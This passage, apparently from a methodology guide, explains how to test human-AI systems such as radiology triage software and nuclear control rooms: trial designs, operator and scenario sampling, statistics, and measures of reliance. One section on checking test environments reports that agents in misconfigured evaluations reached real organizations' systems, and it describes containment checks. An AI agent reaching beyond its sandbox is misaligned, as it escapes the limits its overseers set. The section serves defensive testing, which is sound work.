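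Trials can also conceal from participants that they are dealing with an AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials like this that UK and US researchers held at Colchester and Brize Norton in England in October 2025. The researchers tested whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to someone who shares their priorities. Participants faced decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim. They worked through scenarios first at a desk and then in virtual reality, so that the researchers could record their priorities. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched a participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would delegate to that "medic", and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

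Dstl doesn't explain the concealment, but its likely purpose was to keep opinions about AI from influencing the answers. Someone who distrusts AI might refuse to delegate regardless of what the "medic" had decided. In service, however, medics would know the system is an AI, and the trial can't show whether they would still delegate to it. Testing that would require a second group who knew from the start.

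### Full simulators

Full simulators are most useful when the claim concerns an emergency. The nuclear industry normally uses them, with professional operators, for integrated system validation, which tends to happen late, as a final check before licensing. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, argue for starting much earlier and accepting rougher data while the design can still change. By 2015, Idaho National Laboratory had run nine simulator studies in which licensed reactor operators tried new digital displays for older plants.

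Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI, since a model may change several times before a full simulator is available. A hospital could start with two radiologists at one workstation, replay a weekday's work, and find the worst problems within a week. It would still need to test in the full reading room to learn whether anyone reports a broken feed when three people each assume a colleague will.

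### How people behave when they know it is a test

Even in a perfect copy of the workplace, people usually know they are taking part in a test. Radiology offers some of the best evidence on how much this matters, because researchers can test radiologists on images they have already read at work.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Predicting their clinical performance from the laboratory results would have underestimated them and exaggerated the differences between them.

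Five years later, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found closer agreement between test and clinic. Ten expert readers each reread 200 of their own cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, their test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.69 to 0.73. Another group who read the same test twice agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so the test setting added little inconsistency. Agreement was lowest when readers didn't have the patient's earlier images. The error was in the opposite direction, with scores tending to be higher in the test than in the clinic. But Soh and colleagues had deliberately included up to ten cancers that each reader had missed at work, so some improvement was to be expected.

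The two studies suggest that the direction of the error depends partly on what the test leaves out. Soh and colleagues point out that in earlier studies where radiologists did better in the clinic, they had images or computer assistance there that the test didn't provide. Testers can fix omissions like these.

The physical setting may matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of standard test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own clinics and found no significant overall difference. But both groups knew they were reading a test set, so the comparison can't show whether that knowledge changed how they read.

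Selected cases are harder to make realistic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study of second readers, warns that a test with unusually many cancers may make readers more vigilant, so the rate at which they corrected errors shouldn't be used to estimate the rate in routine screening. The study treats comparisons between its randomized groups as sound because every group saw the same mix of cases. That is reasonable for the direction of an effect, but its size could differ in routine work, because a vigilant reader may catch an AI error that a tired one would accept.

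For the triage claim about missed clots, a reading test can therefore compare radiologists with and without the software, but testers shouldn't use it to predict how many clots the hospital will miss. They can reduce the problem by mixing the selected scans into long runs of normal ones, though this makes sessions longer.

### Silent trials and supervised live use

A silent trial avoids the problem of people reacting to a test they know about, because they never see the system's output. The triage software receives every scan and stores its flags where no radiologist can see them. Testers later compare the flags with the signed reports. They learn whether scans from every machine arrive, how many false alerts a shift would have had, and how long before the report each flag came.

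A silent trial at Thompson and colleagues' hospital would include about 50 clots in four weeks. If the model flagged 45 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 78 and 97 per cent. A sample of this size is enough to expose a serious mismatch with local scanners, but not to confirm that the model meets its specification. The signed reports are also an imperfect reference, because a clot that both the radiologist and the model missed won't appear in the comparison unless somebody follows up the patients.

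The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent software flags a clot that the radiologist missed. Telling the doctors at once protects the patient, but then the trial is no longer fully silent. As one compromise, an independent radiologist can review disagreements soon enough to help the patient and record each intervention.

Good results in a silent trial can justify moving to supervised live use, but they don't predict how staff will behave once they can see the flags. When testers calculate the time saved from silent flags, they assume that somebody opens each flagged scan promptly. Supervised live use tests that assumption, with limits on who uses the system, extra checks on their decisions and a quick way to switch it off.

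Live use also reveals behaviour that a scripted test would not have included. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could read each exam in a viewer with AI support or in their ordinary one. The worklist already showed whether the AI had classified an exam as normal. Some radiologists read the "normal" exams in the AI viewer, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. They did this because doubtful cases went to a meeting with colleagues, and the two viewers didn't display each other's annotations properly.

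As a result, the AI group received more of the easy exams. This would have distorted a simple comparison, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They learned of the habit from feedback sessions with the radiologists and the software's vendor. Measurements alone might have shown only that the two groups differed, so anyone testing a system in live use should also talk to the people using it.

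### Checking the test environment

In every setting, the test's effects also need to stay within their intended limits. A test copy of the triage system that still contains the hospital's paging addresses can page a doctor about a simulated patient. In a silent trial, a flag that appears on the worklist by mistake changes the staff behaviour that the trial was supposed to leave unaffected.

The danger is greater with AI agents because they can take actions the testers didn't foresee. In 2026, agents in misconfigured evaluations reached the systems of real organizations. Labeling an environment a simulation doesn't stop an agent from reaching real systems if it has a working network connection and valid credentials.

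Testers should therefore test the environment before they put an agent in it. A tester working inside the environment tries to open an outside website, send an email and log in to a real service with any password she finds there. Each attempt should fail, and the monitoring should record it. Allowing only listed connections is safer than blocking known bad ones, because a list of bad ones is never complete. Someone outside the test should watch the traffic and be able to cut it off. Testers should repeat the checks after every configuration change, since one new tool can open a route that was previously closed.

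Isolating an agent makes a test less realistic. An agent that would normally search the web or email a supplier can't do so in a sealed environment, and may fail for that reason alone. Testers can supply recorded web pages and a dummy supplier, but they need to check that these respond as the real ones would, including when the agent sends something unexpected.

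## Choosing operators and scenarios, and how many of each

A test can include only some of a system's users and some of the situations they will meet, so the choice of both determines how far the results apply to the rest. A hospital that tests its triage software only during the day shift, for example, learns little about how a junior radiologist will use it alone at night.

### Which operators to include

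O'Hara and colleagues advise testers to list the operator characteristics that could change the result, then choose a sample that varies in each of them. Their list for nuclear plants includes qualifications, experience, age, eyesight and other physical abilities. They also want each test crew to have the same mix of roles as a real shift, because a crew runs the plant together. For triage software, the list might include a radiologist's years of experience, training with the software, usual shift and how often they read lung scans.

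Experience can cause errors. People who have used an old interface for 20 years may reach for where a control used to be, so NUREG-0711 asks testers to check for such habits when a new interface replaces an old one. Testers would miss this problem if they sampled only newcomers.

A tester can get a suitable mix of operators by stratified sampling, which means dividing them into groups and choosing at random from each. For example, a hypothetical hospital has 40 radiologists and can test 12 of them.

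| Group | In the hospital | In the test | Clots missed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, days | 20 | 3 | 4% |
| Junior, days | 8 | 3 | 6% |
| Senior, nights | 8 | 3 | 6% |
| Junior, nights | 4 | 3 | 16% |

If the tester had drawn names in proportion to the size of each group, only one junior night radiologist would have taken part. By drawing three from each group, she learns more about the group she has most reason to worry about, but she also gives that group too much weight in the simple average, which is 8 per cent. Weighting each group by its share of the staff gives 6 per cent, which is the better estimate for the hospital if everyone reads the same number of scans. She should also report the junior night radiologists' 16 per cent, because the hospital-wide average doesn't describe the radiologists who read scans at night.

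Managers often prefer to send their best people to a test. O'Hara and colleagues cite Baker and Marshall, who discourage using only highly experienced and motivated participants because they "tend to perform well with almost any reasonable system". A good crew can make up for a confusing display, and the display then looks better in the test results than it is.

Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI. They might learn the software faster than their colleagues or trust it too much, so the tester can't tell whether their results are better or worse than those of typical operators would be. Members of the design team know where the model is weak and what each message means, so a badly worded warning won't confuse them. People who took part in an earlier test have a similar advantage, and may also remember the scenarios.

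Drawing names from the staff rota and giving people working time to take part avoids most of these problems. Staff must still be free to refuse, so the tester should record who declined and check whether they differ from those who agreed. If every night radiologist declines, the hospital has no evidence about night shifts, however many others take part.

The workforce can also change after the test. O'Hara and Wachtel give the example of a change in the qualifications operators need. A hospital that starts sending its night scans to an outside company has also changed its operators, even if the software stays the same.

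### Students in place of licensed operators

Licensed reactor operators are scarce and busy, and a study with only a few of them can detect only large effects. According to *The Nrc Human Performance Test Facility*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a project in spring 2012 to buy a low-cost simulator for control room research. It then worked with the University of Central Florida to test students on simplified versions of operators' tasks. The researchers called their principle "equal but different", meaning that the simplified tasks should place the same kind and amount of mental demand on students as real tasks place on operators.

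Lin, Matthews and colleagues re-analysed three earlier studies to check whether this had worked (*Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, 2022). In two of them, 71 students and 18 operators did the same 12 steps on the same type of touchscreen simulator, checking instruments, watching readings for a change and moving controls. Afterwards they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Neither these ratings nor measures of heart rhythm, brain activity and blood flow differed significantly between the two groups.

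However, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two groups are the same, especially when one has only 18 members. With samples of 71 and 18, the margin of error on the difference between the averages is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), so the study could have missed a moderate difference. On a second questionnaire, the operators did report significantly lower demands than the students in three respects, including judging positions and quantities.

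In the third study, 30 operators followed a 69-step emergency procedure on a conventional panel. Twelve rated their workload high, compared with one of the 18 operators on the touchscreen. The equipment, the procedure and the people all differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Ratings also varied widely among the 30, as another 12 rated their workload low. Some of that variation may come from their roles, because one operator in each pair had 30 steps and the other had 39.

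The student sample was four times as large as the sample of 18 operators, and some problems affected both groups. In a later re-analysis, the NRC found that both students and operators underestimated their workload compared with the physical measures, and that both had to attempt actions repeatedly. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from the same programme in *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 7*. Students and operators said that a touchscreen was less work than a keyboard and mouse, but by the physical measures it was more. A designer who had tested only students would still have learned not to rely on people's own ratings of their workload.

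The researchers lost evidence about expertise. Lin and colleagues compared the two groups' workload but not their accuracy. Simplifying the tasks also removed much of the knowledge an operator needs to notice that a plausible recommendation is wrong. Students are therefore useful for comparing two screen layouts before experts see either, but they can't show whether licensed operators will catch an AI's errors.

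Even people who know the job well can be the wrong participants. Dickerson and colleagues used instructors from the NRC's training centre to compare touchscreen simulators with conventional panels, and based their usability scores on six people. This was a sensible way to find awkward controls, but O'Hara and Wachtel rule out both instructors and engineers for a final validation.

### Which scenarios to include

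Scenarios need as much variety as operators. O'Hara and colleagues vary them by the state of the plant, the tasks people must do and the circumstances that make those tasks harder, such as fatigue or a sudden rise in workload. The table gives examples of the main kinds of scenario for the triage system.

| Kind of scenario | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | An ordinary weekday queue with a few clots and a few false alerts | Whether the software helps in routine work |
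| Degraded | The model runs 20 minutes late | Whether radiologists notice and change how they work |
| Multiple failures | The data feed breaks while one radiologist is away and the phones are busy | Whether anyone takes charge |
| Misleading information | The model leaves a large clot unflagged, and the referral mentions only a cough | Whether radiologists look beyond what the system tells them |

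Designers plan for the failures they can foresee, usually one at a time. O'Hara and Wachtel point out that nuclear plants must be designed to withstand any single failure, but that multiple failures frequently occur in practice. Operators help defend against multiple failures, so a test limited to single failures would leave out some of the situations where operators matter most.

To test how a crew handles misleading information, a scenario should combine a fault with the loss of the alarms or readings that usually reveal it. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a break in a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water leak into the clean side of the plant. The radiation alarms that would normally reveal the leak also fail, so the crew has to work out the cause from other readings that don't fit together.

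They also recommend scenarios that invite mistakes. For example, people often make mode errors, believing equipment is in one mode when it is in another. A triage scenario could begin just after a technician has put the software into silent mode for maintenance. The radiologists would see no flags and might conclude that there are no clots.

Testers tend to avoid such scenarios. O'Hara and colleagues warn that testers may prefer scenarios that can only end well, are easy to stage, or match the textbook accidents crews have trained for. Familiar scenarios are hard to avoid when the system is small. *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of new digital turbine controls at a US nuclear plant. The testers tried not to repeat scenarios from the design work or the operators' training, but this was difficult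 because the controls had few functions and the simulator could reproduce only a limited number of malfunctions.

Combinations quickly become too numerous to test. If the queue, the staffing, the state of the model and the type of case can each take three values, there are 81 possible scenarios. Nine carefully chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, such as a long queue with a stopped model, at least once. They can't include every set of three, so the tester should add any combination of three or more values that the hazard analysis has identified as dangerous.

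The tester should also separate scenarios meant to estimate ordinary performance from those meant to find weaknesses. If half the sessions contain a broken feed, the average delay across all sessions doesn't describe any real hospital. To estimate the average delay in a real hospital, she would have to weight each kind of session by how often its conditions occur there, and nobody knows how often rare combinations occur.

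### Dividing the scenarios among crews

A full scenario can take half a day, so crews often can't run every scenario. O'Hara and colleagues explain how carelessly assigning scenarios to crews can let a poor design pass. Suppose a weak crew gets the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets the difficult ones. Both succeed, and the design passes. If the crews had swapped, the weak crew might have failed the difficult scenarios and exposed a problem.

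Random assignment would even this out if there were many crews, but with four or six it can easily produce the same bad match. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately balancing the assignment so that each crew gets a similar range of easy and difficult scenarios.

*Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes such a plan for the third reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland, which has a fully digital control room. In 2019, six licensed crews worked in a full simulator on four scenarios: one of normal operation, one of abnormal operation and two emergencies. Each scenario was planned to last three to six hours. Each crew did two different scenarios, which made 12 trials, three of each scenario. Four scenarios can form six pairs, so six crews are just enough for every pair to occur once.

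Crews didn't know which scenarios they would get or how many there were. They also promised in writing not to discuss the scenarios, because later crews might otherwise have heard about an emergency and been ready for it.

The order of scenarios matters too, because crews learn from one and get tired before the next. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a Latin square, in which each scenario appears once in each position. Their example has three crews, who work in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each scenario comes first once, second once and last once. However, two of the three crews do B straight after A, and none does A straight after B. If A contains a clue that helps with B, this arrangement doesn't reveal it or cancel it out. With four scenarios and four crews, a better arrangement is possible:

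| Crew | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Here each scenario also follows each of the others exactly once. With three scenarios, the tester needs six crews for the same balance, one for each possible order.

### When danger is common in the test but rare at work

A test needs enough dangerous cases to measure how operators handle them, so testers usually include far more than operators would meet at work. O'Hara and colleagues point out that simulated failures come so often in a short test that crews expect them, whereas real failures interrupt long periods of quiet monitoring. They describe an alarm study by Reiersen, Baker and Marshall that tried to avoid this by using scenarios of about four hours and starting the faults only after the second hour. During each scenario, participants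 brought a turbine up to 92 per cent power.

Braarud and colleagues instead cut the routine parts of a long turbine start-up and ran short scenarios on the steps that the new controls affected. This suited their purpose because operators themselves began the action in many of those steps. A test of supervision would need to keep the uneventful stretches.

Rarity can change people's decisions even when they stay fully alert. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make uncertain judgements, shows how. Suppose that each scan leaves the radiologist with some degree of suspicion, which averages 0 for scans without a clot and *d* for scans with one. Both vary from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 1. The radiologist reports a clot when suspicion passes a threshold. If a share *p* of scans show a clot, and a miss is as bad as *w* false alarms, the best threshold is

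threshold = d/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (p × w)] / d

where ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold rises as clots become rarer. This is reasonable, because a vague shadow is less likely to be a clot when few scans contain one, but it means that the radiologist misses a larger share of the clots that do occur.

Clots are rarer among the scans that triage software leaves unflagged than among all scans. At Thompson and colleagues' hospital, 15 per cent of the lung scans showed a clot. Given the model's sensitivity and specificity, 1.8 per cent of unflagged scans would show one. The next table compares this with a test in which half of all scans show a clot. The values *d* = 2.5 and *w* = 5 are invented.

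| Scans | Share with a clot | Clots the radiologist misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, without AI | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| Test, scans the AI leaves unflagged | 9.5% | 16% | 7% |
| Work, without AI | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Work, scans the AI leaves unflagged | 1.8% | 38% | 1% |

At work, the radiologist's miss rate on clots that the model also misses rises by about 27 percentage points, with no loss of skill or attention. In the test it rises by only 13 points, so the test shows about half the harm.

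These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions. The model assumes that radiologists know how common clots are and adjust perfectly, but real people probably adjust less. Scans the AI misses may also be harder than average, which would change every row.

If clots are as rare in the test as they are at work, at 1.8 per cent of unflagged scans, a tester would need almost 2,800 unflagged scans to include 50 clots. The tester could instead hide a few test cases in ordinary work over several months. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a fictional weapon to the image of a real bag. A hospital that did this would have to make sure that no invented scan entered a real patient's record or delayed a real patient's report.

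### How many operators and how many cases

Radiology researchers often use a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several readers each judge the same cases with and without the AI. Half the readers start with the AI and half without it. Several weeks pass before they see the same cases again, so that they are less likely to remember them. Testers also save the AI's output beforehand, so that everyone sees the same advice.

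For each reader and case, the tester records 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the score without AI from the score with it. The average of these differences is the gain from AI, so an average of 0.05 means the AI raised accuracy by 5 percentage points.

That average would change if the tester repeated the study with other people or other cases, for three reasons. Some operators gain more from AI than others, some cases benefit more than others, and a particular operator may react to a particular case in a way that neither explains. Statisticians measure each kind of variation by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. With *J* operators and *K* cases,

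variance of the average gain = a/J + b/K + c/(J × K)

where *a* is the variance between operators, *b* the variance between cases and *c* what remains. The square root of the result is the standard error, which describes how far the average gain would typically be from the true one. The table uses the invented values *a* = 0.0064, *b* = 0.04 and *c* = 0.16.

| Operators | Cases | a/J | b/K | c/(J × K) | Standard error |
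|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.00107 | 0.00040 | 0.00027 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.00107 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | 0.034 |
| 24 | 100 | 0.00027 | 0.00040 | 0.00007 | 0.027 |

Increasing the number of cases tenfold reduced the standard error less than increasing the number of operators fourfold. With six operators, the standard error can't fall below 0.033 however many cases they read, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of cases.

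The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly twice the standard error. With six operators and 100 cases, an observed gain of 5 points would have a margin of about 8 points, so the AI might have made the operators perform worse. The true margin is wider, because the tester has to estimate the variation between operators from only six people.

The square root of *a* is 0.08, so operators' true gains have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the average gain is 5 points and the gains follow a bell curve, about 27 per cent of operators would do worse with the AI than without it. A hospital might accept the average gain and still want to identify those operators.

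A common mistake is to treat 600 judgements by six people as 600 independent results. With the values above, this would give a standard error of 0.019, less than half the correct figure, and would make a gain that might be due to chance look well established.

To estimate the three variances, the tester arranges the differences in a grid with a row for each operator and a column for each case. The tester then runs an analysis of variance, a standard procedure that gives three numbers called mean squares, for the rows, the columns and the remainder. Adding the first two, subtracting the third and dividing by *J* × *K* gives the variance of the average gain. In the six-operator example, the mean squares would be about 0.80, 0.40 and 0.16, so the variance is (0.80 + 0.40 − 0.16) / 600 = 0.0017, as in the table. A small pilot study can supply the values for planning a larger one, though estimates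 from a few operators are rough.

More operators aren't always the best use of a limited budget. If the total number of judgements *N* is fixed, the formula gives the smallest error when *J* is close to the square root of *a* × *N*/*b*. For 600 judgements in each condition, that is about ten operators reading 60 cases each, with a standard error of 0.040. With 24 operators reading 25 cases each, the standard error would be 0.046, because 25 cases are too few to represent the cases left out of the test.

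The operators also don't all have to read the same cases. Suppose that 24 operators form four groups, and each group reads its own 100 cases with and without AI. Each person does as much work as before, but the test now covers 400 cases, and the standard error falls from 0.027 to 0.021. But somebody has to find 300 more cases and establish the right answer for each.

The formula also shows that some claims need very large tests to confirm. One triage claim was that radiologists' miss rate on clots the model misses rises by at most 2 percentage points. If 40 radiologists each read the same 50 such scans, they would produce 2,000 judgements in each condition. With the invented variances, the standard error would still be 3.2 percentage points, mostly because there are only 50 different scans. A test of that size could detect a large rise but couldn't confirm the 2-point limit. The hospital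 would have to pool scans and radiologists with other hospitals, or justify a looser limit.

None of these calculations corrects for poor selection. Adding more hand-picked experts makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to such experts.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Some claims concern a failure that should almost never happen, such as an operator approving a dangerous command. Ruling out a miss rate of 10 per cent took 29 alerts in a row without a miss. By the same reasoning, a tester who sees no failure in 299 independent trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. When no failures occur, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

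Trials with the same operator aren't independent, however. Someone who reads each command carefully will probably do so again, and someone who approves commands out of habit may miss several. Statisticians describe this likeness by a correlation between 0 and 1. If each operator does *m* trials and the correlation within operators is *r*, then

effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

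Suppose 12 operators do 25 trials each without a failure, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. Dividing 3 by 88 gives an upper limit of about 3.4 per cent, more than three times the 1 per cent limit for 300 independent trials. The next table also uses a correlation of 0.1.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
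|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 88 | 3.4% |
| 12 | 250 | 3,000 | 116 | 2.6% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 41 | 25 | 1,025 | 301 | 1.0% |

Running ten times as many trials with the same 12 operators barely helps. However many trials they completed, the results would count as no more than 120 independent trials, and the limit would not fall below about 2.5 per cent.

This calculation is approximate because its correction comes from the statistics of averages and is less exact when there are no failures. A test without failures also gives no information about the correlation, so the tester has to take a value from earlier studies and check how much a higher one would change the limit. Repeating the same scenario creates a similar dependence, so three hundred trials with one dangerous command are good evidence about that command but weak evidence about any other.

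The correlation can also cause a test to miss unsafe operators. If one operator in 12 approved every command without reading it, a random sample of 12 operators would have a 35 per cent chance of including no such operator. All 300 trials could then succeed even though a twelfth of the workforce provided no check.

### When only a few crews are available

Nuclear validations rarely have enough crews for such calculations. Each Olkiluoto scenario ran three times. If crews failed a scenario 30 per cent of the time, there would still be a 34 per cent chance that all three runs succeeded. O'Hara and colleagues consider it unlikely that formal methods for setting sample size will apply to validation tests, and leave the number to judgement. They would accept fewer crews where automation leaves operators little influence on the result, where selection and rigorous training make crews much alike,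 or where every crew faces the same conditions. These reasons justify a small sample only if they still hold after the test, so a plant that relies on its crews' rigorous training can't later shorten that training.

Braarud and colleagues had only one crew, with four people in the test. The crew had 11 scenarios planned over about two days. Braarud and colleagues divided it into two teams and had both do two of the scenarios, to get at least some idea of how users differ. They call the sample "not ideal" but the minimum that would suffice, given that the turbine controls were a limited upgrade and not a safety system.

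The test still found design problems, which the team ranked by importance. One crew is often enough to find such problems, because a display that misleads one trained operator will probably mislead others. But one crew's success is weak evidence that another crew would succeed, and two teams from the same crew share training and habits. The argument for using only one crew would be much weaker for an AI that could cause serious harm.

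With so few crews, the judgement depends largely on the margin between their results and the limit. In a hypothetical example, a crew must report a broken data feed within 30 minutes, and six crews test each of two designs.

| Design | Minutes taken by the six crews | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 12, 14, 19, 22, 26, 29 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

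Both designs pass six times out of six, but their tolerance limits differ. If the six results follow a bell curve, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of crews would finish within the average plus 3.7 standard deviations. This limit is about 19 minutes for design A and 45 for design B, so only A has a convincing margin. Reaction times often don't follow a bell curve because a few are very slow, so the tester should treat even the 19 minutes with some caution.

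A simpler check makes no assumption about the curve. If the next crew comes from the same population as the six in the test, it has a one in seven chance of being slower than all of them. That is a serious weakness for design B, where the slowest crew had a minute to spare. With 19 crews, the chance would be one in 20.

The tester can also save crews for the questions that only crews can answer, and use individual radiologists or students for the rest. O'Hara and colleagues recommend a pilot study to check the scenarios and measurements, preferably with people who won't take part in the main test. If the same people have to do both, the pilot should use different scenarios from the main test.

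Even a few crews can disagree for reasons that need explaining. In one Olkiluoto scenario, a phone call was meant to persuade the crew to move from the main control room to the remote shutdown station. Some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others didn't want to leave at all. Leitner and Miller attribute this to the difficulty of conveying how dangerous the situation was, and report that crew members were sometimes unsure what the test expected of them. The script could have caused the disagreement, though real crews may also disagree about when to evacuate. A tester could check by rewriting the call and giving it to new crews, but averaging the old results wouldn't help because no crew behaved like the average.

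## Measuring the joint performance of operator and AI

If radiologists using an AI diagnose 83 per cent of test cases correctly, a hospital still can't tell whether they would have done as well without the AI, or whether the AI would have done better alone. Testers therefore need to measure the operators alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same cases. Researchers call each condition an arm of the study.

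| Missing arm | Question that goes unanswered |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | Does the AI improve on what operators already achieve? |
| AI alone | Do operators correct the AI more often than they spoil its right answers? |
| Both together | What do operators do once they see the AI's output? |

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians using GPT-4, physicians without it, and GPT-4 alone. The 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources, and the other had only the usual sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians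 without it. This suggests that GPT-4 had a lot to offer and that physicians made little use of it, which the physicians' scores alone would not have shown. However, the AI-alone score also depends on how well the researchers wrote the prompt.

The joint arm can take several forms. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion on a case or the second. Both arrangements did better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

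Some tests need a fourth arm, in which people reconsider their answers without the AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. After answering unaided, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that looks up medical texts and cites them. They rated whether each cited text supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The study can't show how much of this gain came from CORA, because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look and no group had a second look without it.

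### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues published counts detailed enough to work out how well physicians performed when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

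When CORA was wrong, physicians ended with fewer right answers than they started with. The overall gain doesn't show this loss because CORA was usually right. CORA alone would also have given 36 more right answers than the physicians who used it.

Chanda and colleagues measured reliance only where CORA's answer could have changed the result. In 171 decisions the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them (64.3 per cent). In 48 decisions the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6 per cent). Perfect reliance would score 100 per cent on both measures. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

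The same harm can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. In a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 12 observations in which a pathologist became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer. That is 0.2 per cent of all 5,264 observations, but 10 per cent of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. Even 10 per cent may understate the risk, because the 120 may include observations that the pathologist would have got wrong without the AI.

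Operators can also make mistakes when the AI gives no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. A radiologist who overlooks a clot in a scan the AI did not flag may have made an error of omission. Testers will miss such errors if they score only the operator's responses to alerts.

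### How each measure can mislead

| Measure | Usual way to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Compare the final decision with an independently established answer | A careless operator can be right by luck |
| Time | Software logs | A quick decision may mean a skipped check |
| Right and wrong advice accepted | Logs, plus the right answer to each case | The acceptance rate for all advice depends on how often the AI is right |
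| Workload | Questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index | A low rating may mean that operators have stopped checking |
| Situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely next | Ratings, or factual questions during a scenario | People don't know what they have overlooked |
| Trust | Questionnaire | Trust may not match the AI's actual reliability |

Completion time is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy. In the 2024 trial, physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565. The difference was not significant. In a later trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A hospital might accept the extra time in a clinic but not in an emergency department.

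Boring, Joe and colleagues (2015) point out in *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* that a quick task can still demand considerable effort, and that users may prefer a system that feels faster even when it isn't.

People can trust an AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an LLM's answers more when they included citations, even randomly chosen ones. Trust can also change over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Schmutz and colleagues in which trust in an AI teammate tended to decline because people had overestimated the AI at first. A questionnaire given after the first session would record the higher initial trust.

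Self-ratings of situation awareness can miss problems that the operator hasn't noticed. A radiologist who doesn't know that the data feed is broken may honestly report that she knew what was going on. Testers can instead check her knowledge against the facts by pausing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking her when the last scan was analysed. However, she might know the answer and still not realise that she ought to report it.

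### Why actions need explaining

Suppose an alert appears on a radiologist's screen at 14:03 and she opens the scan at 14:15. She may have missed the alert, judged it false, assumed a colleague was dealing with it, or been on the phone about a sicker patient. The log shows the same 12-minute delay in every case, so it can't show what she knew or believed. A louder alert would help if she missed this one, but would only interrupt her if she was on an urgent call. Eye tracking could show whether she looked at the alert, but not whether she understood it.

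The tester can ask the operator about the delay soon afterwards, while they watch a recording of the screen. Her account is useful evidence, but she may forget details or offer reasons that make her look competent. Operators' confidence is also a poor guide to their performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would reveal a fault. Testers needed to know where the defects were to discover that the checking had failed, since a log would have shown only that the participants checked and a questionnaire only that they felt sure.

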